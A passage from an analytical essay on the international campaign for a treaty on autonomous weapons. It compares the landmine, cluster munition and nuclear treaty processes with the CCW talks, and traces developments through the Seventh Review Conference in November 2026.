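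Despite the screening, the United States took part in Oslo and proposed a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners lobbied successfully against these changes. Under a consensus rule, the other states would have had to accept some of them or end the talks without a treaty.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. When the CCW's Third Review Conference declined to negotiate on them in November 2006, Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own process. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo endorsed the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008. Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. According to Human Rights Watch, attendance at these meetings peaked at 138 countries, but only those that endorsed the Wellington declaration could negotiate the final text. In Dublin on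 30 May 2008, 15 months after the first conference, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation. The rules again allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, but nobody called for one.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic believe that the prospect of a vote encouraged states to compromise. That is plausible, but its effect in these two cases cannot be separated from that of the declarations, because governments that have already promised to conclude a ban by a set date should find agreement easier under any voting rule.

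The nuclear weapons treaty is a better test of voting. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and in 2015 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final declaration at their review conference. The General Assembly then set up a working group, which recommended negotiations, and in December 2016 the Assembly called a conference open to all UN members. Delegates met in New York for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. The Assembly's resolution stated the conference's purpose, and no state had to sign a pledge to attend. Most opponents stayed away. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the treaty, but adoption required only a two-thirds majority, so one vote could not block it.

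"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" gives 113 votes in favour of opening these negotiations, and "An Agenda for Action" gives 123. The figures come from different votes. Reif (2016), in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 27 October by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) shows that 113 members voted in favour in the full Assembly on 23 December, and 32 did not vote. The 2022 report cites the December resolution, so its figure should be 113, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

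### An independent process or the General Assembly

The 2021 paper compares the two routes more fully. Human Rights Watch and the clinic consider independent processes faster. Canada and its partners went from a first meeting to an adopted landmine treaty in less than a year. The nuclear negotiations took about seven months from the Assembly's resolution, but several years of conferences and a working group preceded that resolution. The comparison slightly overstates the independent route's speed advantage, because the landmine campaign had also been working for years before the Ottawa meeting.

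The General Assembly has more authority because nearly every state is a member, so opponents find its treaties harder to dismiss. But campaigners have less access there. They had a role almost equal to that of governments in the landmine and cluster munitions talks, while at the nuclear treaty talks in New York they could attend plenary sessions but not the closed meetings that settled the text. Human Rights Watch has an obvious interest in campaigners' access, although its members' expertise did improve the earlier treaties, for example on assistance to victims.

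In 2022 the two organisations dropped their earlier preference for an independent process and recommended either that or a General Assembly process. The first needs a government willing to host and lead it, and the second needs enough votes to pass a resolution.

### Objections from sympathetic governments

"An Agenda for Action" addresses governments that want a treaty but hesitate to negotiate it outside the CCW. Some had told Human Rights Watch privately that leaving might make them appear to be acting in bad faith, especially after states tabled three new proposals in March 2022. The paper answers that two of these, a US-led set of principles and a British manual, would not be binding, and that the third, a protocol, had no realistic chance of success. It adds that states could keep talking in the CCW while negotiating elsewhere, and that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate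 framework", which leaves room for others.

The wording supports them, but states' reluctance to leave the CCW was political. *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), by the British disarmament group Article 36, criticised Norway, the Netherlands and Germany, among other states, for calling the CCW the only appropriate forum. Norway's position was particularly discouraging because it had led the move outside the CCW on cluster munitions.

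Another worry was that a treaty made outside the UN would lack legitimacy. Human Rights Watch and the clinic reply that UN agencies took part in the independent processes that produced the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and that the Secretary-General is the depositary of both treaties and convenes their meetings. They also compare membership. In October 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, far more than the CCW, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110. The first figure is impressive, but the second shows only that an independent treaty can attract about as many parties as a CCW protocol. Governments that still doubt the independent route could use the General Assembly.

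"An Agenda for Action" responds to the objection that major military powers might stay away by arguing that any state could join a new process if it accepted the purpose. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of those that had used or produced them. These fractions count countries, not weapons, and China, Russia and the United States did not take part. The paper sees an advantage if the major powers refuse to join, because they will not be there to weaken the text.

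Finally, some governments value the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against security. Human Rights Watch and the clinic reply that supporters of a treaty share the security concerns, and repeat their 2021 argument about arms races and proliferation. This does not fully answer the objection, because a government may worry that an enemy will keep autonomous weapons after its own country has given them up. The report's only separate answer to that worry is the hope that a treaty would influence states outside it.

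### How well the precedents fit

All three of the report's cases ended in a treaty, so they cannot show how often leaving a consensus forum fails or how the failures differ from the successes. The CCW's record is more mixed than the report suggests. The same Review Conference that failed to ban landmines banned blinding lasers by consensus, after the United States dropped its opposition and became a leading supporter. Consensus blocks a treaty when a determined state objects, and by the end none objected to the laser ban. This precedent weakens the general case against the CCW, but it offers little hope for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because Russia's opposition was hardening.

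In 2021, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaigns on blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They concluded that the killer robots campaign was copying methods that did not suit autonomous weapons. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs, and opponents of lasers could appeal to the fear of going blind. But autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury and are not a distinct kind of object that campaigners can picture.

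Rosert and Sauer also thought it too early to leave the CCW. Scholars of international norms estimate that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of all states back it, including influential ones. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban, mostly from the global South, and saw no government willing to lead as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

By November 2022, support for regulation had grown. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* put support for a legal instrument at 68 states in December 2021, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand were calling for new law. The following October, 70 countries told the General Assembly's First Committee that they supported "internationally agreed rules and limits", according to Human Rights Watch (2022). That is more than a third of the UN's 193 members, though the phrase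 does not commit them to a treaty. The effort still lacked leadership, and several of the European governments best placed to host negotiations preferred to keep working within the CCW.

Rosert and Sauer proposed changing the CCW instead of leaving it. They argue that consensus is the convention's traditional practice but not necessarily a requirement, so supporters could press for a majority vote. "An Agenda for Action" does not discuss this option. It would have kept the process inside the UN, but the mandate that states adopted in December 2021 was a serious obstacle. According to the United Nations report, the mandate expressly required the GGE to work and adopt its report by consensus. Supporters would have had to overturn an established practice against the wishes of the states it protected, some of which might then have walked out. If those states left, supporters would have lost the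 participation of the major powers, which was the main reason for staying.

Whether a treaty is worth having without those powers depends partly on which earlier treaty it would resemble. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so it has not obliged any state to give up warheads. By contrast, states have destroyed more than 55 million mines under the landmine treaty. Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between the two. The leading military powers value them highly, as they do nuclear weapons, but many smaller countries could build or buy them. A treaty among those smaller countries would restrict weapons they might otherwise acquire, and could shrink the export market for countries that stay out.

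The best defence of such treaties is that they can also influence states that never sign. Rosert and Sauer cite the political scientist Adam Bower, who credits the landmine ban with a "social power" that leads even non-members to comply. Human Rights Watch and the clinic report that many of the 47 countries that held cluster munitions but had not joined the convention banning them were phasing them out. Opponents sometimes change their minds, too. Britain opposed negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW in 2006 and later joined the convention. The realistic alternative in 2022 was a weak CCW outcome rather than a strong treaty that included Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch and the clinic expected the CCW to produce a voluntary commitment at best.

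This influence has limits. Russia, which never joined the convention on cluster munitions, used them repeatedly in Ukraine in 2022, and some states have since withdrawn from one or both of the independent treaties. Stigma also depends on whether outsiders can see a violation. A landmine or an unexploded submunition remains in the ground as evidence, whereas the dispute over the Kargu-2 showed how hard it is to tell whether a drone chose its own target. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still bind its members through national laws, procurement rules and weapons reviews, but outsiders would find it much harder to shame a country that refused to join.

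## What happened from 2023 to November 2026

Neither route that "An Agenda for Action" recommended has led to treaty negotiations. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the General Assembly, one of those routes, but left the drafting to the CCW.

### The General Assembly

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Austria led the effort, and Russia and India were among the four opponents. The resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to gather governments' views. In his report of July 2024, he called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

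A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It set up informal consultations in New York, which delegates from 96 countries attended in May 2025. The consultations were open to countries outside the CCW, which make up about a third of the UN's members. The third resolution passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It urged the CCW's parties to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations.

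None of these resolutions authorised negotiations, and they passed by large majorities partly because they committed governments to little. The United States voted for the first two while opposing a treaty. It voted against the third, as did Russia and Israel.

No government has launched an independent process either. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February 2023, and Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that drew more than 140 countries. These resembled the conferences that preceded the nuclear weapons ban, but neither host then invited states to negotiate. In November 2026 the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, was still urging Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process", as Magnus Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a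 treaty.

### The rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE a more specific mandate: to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Delegates could therefore draft the contents of a possible treaty without first agreeing to have one. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. From its second session in 2024, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented.

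By December 2025 the draft contained much of what Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had proposed in 2021. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) covered systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, even if a person had set the target parameters beforehand. It prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during an operation.

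The draft worded most of these measures with "should", and several of its outright prohibitions, such as the one on attacking civilians, only repeated existing law. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, although it recommended restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects. It referred to international law in general but did not mention human rights law.

Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128 parties.

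The GGE still had to adopt its report by consensus. WILPF reported that Belgium warned in March 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, and delegates spent much of the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, doing that. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three sources. American and Russian diplomats had delegates remove requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a duty to take ethical considerations into account, and a provision that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. This took about 15 hours behind closed doors. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

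The draft of December 2025 contained the ethics clause but not the words "predictable" and "reliable", so some of the language the group lost in September 2026 had been added only that year. The provision on verification mattered more because, read literally, it would have ruled out weapons that choose their own targets. That may be why the two governments would not accept it.

In den Bosch called the agreed report "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains both his remark and Austria's complaint that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted the report to serve as the basis for negotiations. However, in a statement on the report, published by the United Nations, Türkiye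 said that references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

### Human Rights Watch goes back to the CCW

In 2024 Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to negotiate in a new forum. On 1 September 2026 Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of "An Agenda for Action", asked the GGE to adopt the draft text "in either its current form or a stronger one" and the Review Conference to adopt a negotiating mandate. The statement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), still called for a ban on weapons that target people and for references to human rights law, but she said these changes could wait for the negotiations. She also asked that the word "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase Türkiye quoted a few days later,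 "human" applies only to "judgment".

Human Rights Watch did not change course after the report was weakened. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it wrote that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but gave states a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Four days before the Review Conference, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

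This does not strictly contradict the 2022 report, which said that states could keep talking in the CCW while they negotiated elsewhere. But nobody was negotiating elsewhere, and the CCW still had the consensus rule that the report blamed for the deadlock. Human Rights Watch probably made a practical judgement, since the CCW had a draft and a growing group of willing states, and no government had offered to lead a process outside it. Asking for a mandate also carried little risk, because a refusal would strengthen the case for leaving.

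### The Seventh Review Conference

A dispute over observers nearly stopped the conference from starting. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas because Russia wanted new limits on observers. Observers could speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and their whole session would have to stop if any state complained. Løvold explains that the target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, though the limits would also have applied to campaigners. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected.

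Russia then blocked the Review Conference's agenda on its opening day, 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. But by the next day, delegations were making statements on autonomous weapons.

They were considering rival proposals for a mandate, including texts from Peru, from Britain, France and Germany, and from the United States. The US government largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). In October, 50 states, including France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under an Irish-led plan, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for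 this timetable at the conference.

Only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, by the count of Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. His article follows that proposal through the last two days, partly from what delegates told him about closed meetings:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, the sign that they were disputed. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
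- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
- During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
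- By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. The session ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). States now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and have not settled whether it will be binding.

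Campaigners treated this as a failure of the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called the result "an empty agreement", and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it more pessimistically, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, also presented the result as progress that left a treaty possible.

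The wording of successive mandates gives the optimists some support. In 2021 states agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. Under the new mandate that instrument could become a protocol, but this would again require consensus, including from Russia and the United States. At the September meeting Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that the CCW was the best possible platform, and that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. This is roughly the position that a reader of the 2022 report would expect from a government that values the forum for its veto.

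The size of the majority depends on the measure. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported the campaign's count of governments that favour binding rules. That autumn, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee. The vote is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because a government can vote for a resolution and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024. The count of 98 is better evidence, but it does not show how many of those governments would act on their stated preference by negotiating outside the CCW or joining a treaty without the major military powers.

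If all 98 governments were parties to the CCW, they would make up more than two-thirds of its members, enough to adopt a text under the rules used for landmines. They would be just over half of the General Assembly's 193 members. That is fewer than the 113 that voted to open the nuclear weapons talks, although some other governments might abstain rather than vote against.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

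While these talks went on, the independent treaties that Human Rights Watch had offered as models lost members. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and their governments said they needed to be free to use the banned weapons to deter an attack.

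Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty has no procedure for suspension, and a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends.

The United States, which has not joined the treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023 and had made at least seven transfers by October 2024. "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" had cited the fact that the United States carried out almost no cluster munition strikes as a sign of the ban's influence. The transfers don't change that record, but they suggest that restraint was easy while neither the United States nor a close partner had much need of the weapon. In November 2024 the United States also approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine had promised never to use them.

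Defenders of the treaties can point out that few states have left and that those states are all in one region. More than 160 states remained in the Mine Ban Treaty, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined it in 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. In June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross still cited both treaties as successes in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

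The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are little help in deciding whether to negotiate inside or outside the CCW, since states can also withdraw from CCW protocols. They give more reason to doubt the 2022 report's hope that a treaty would restrain states that don't join it. Five countries bordering Russia have now decided that they could not rely on such restraint for landmines, which are cheaper and less versatile than autonomous weapons.

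### Weapons in use since 2022

Reports about "AI weapons" often group autonomous weapons with software that recommends targets to people. The treaty the two papers proposed would not cover that software.

The use of recommendation software is much better documented. In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. According to the Washington Post report relayed by NV, US forces used a chatbot from Anthropic, an American AI company, to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

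A person still makes the final choice when using such software, but 20 seconds is too short for much more than a cursory check. Armed forces can lose most of what Human Rights Watch means by meaningful human control without owning an autonomous weapon, and the rolling text would not apply to their use of this software.

Many of the AI-equipped drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons either. A pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the software only steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link.

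A few systems go further. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had attacked Russian targets without human involvement, on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Saker's statement is stronger evidence than the UN report on Libya, because Saker confirmed that its drone had been used autonomously, while the manufacturer of the drone in Libya denied it. But Saker had a product to sell, and the account of the V2U came from Russia's enemy. Neither Saker nor Ukraine's military intelligence identified a specific strike that outsiders could check.

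Even activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not yet spread widely, ABC News reported in November 2026. The ICRC, however, wrote in a June 2026 paper that autonomous weapons "are no longer a distant threat – they are already a reality", and that their use is widespread. This difference is probably due in part to the ICRC's broad definition, which includes weapons that have existed for decades. The ICRC's new concern is the spread of systems that use AI, which makes their effects harder to predict.

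The ICRC also disputes the claim that new technology makes war more humane, citing "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. This fairly answers manufacturers who promised precision. But people approved most of the strikes in those wars, often with software recommending the targets, so the devastation is poor evidence of how weapons that choose their own targets would compare.
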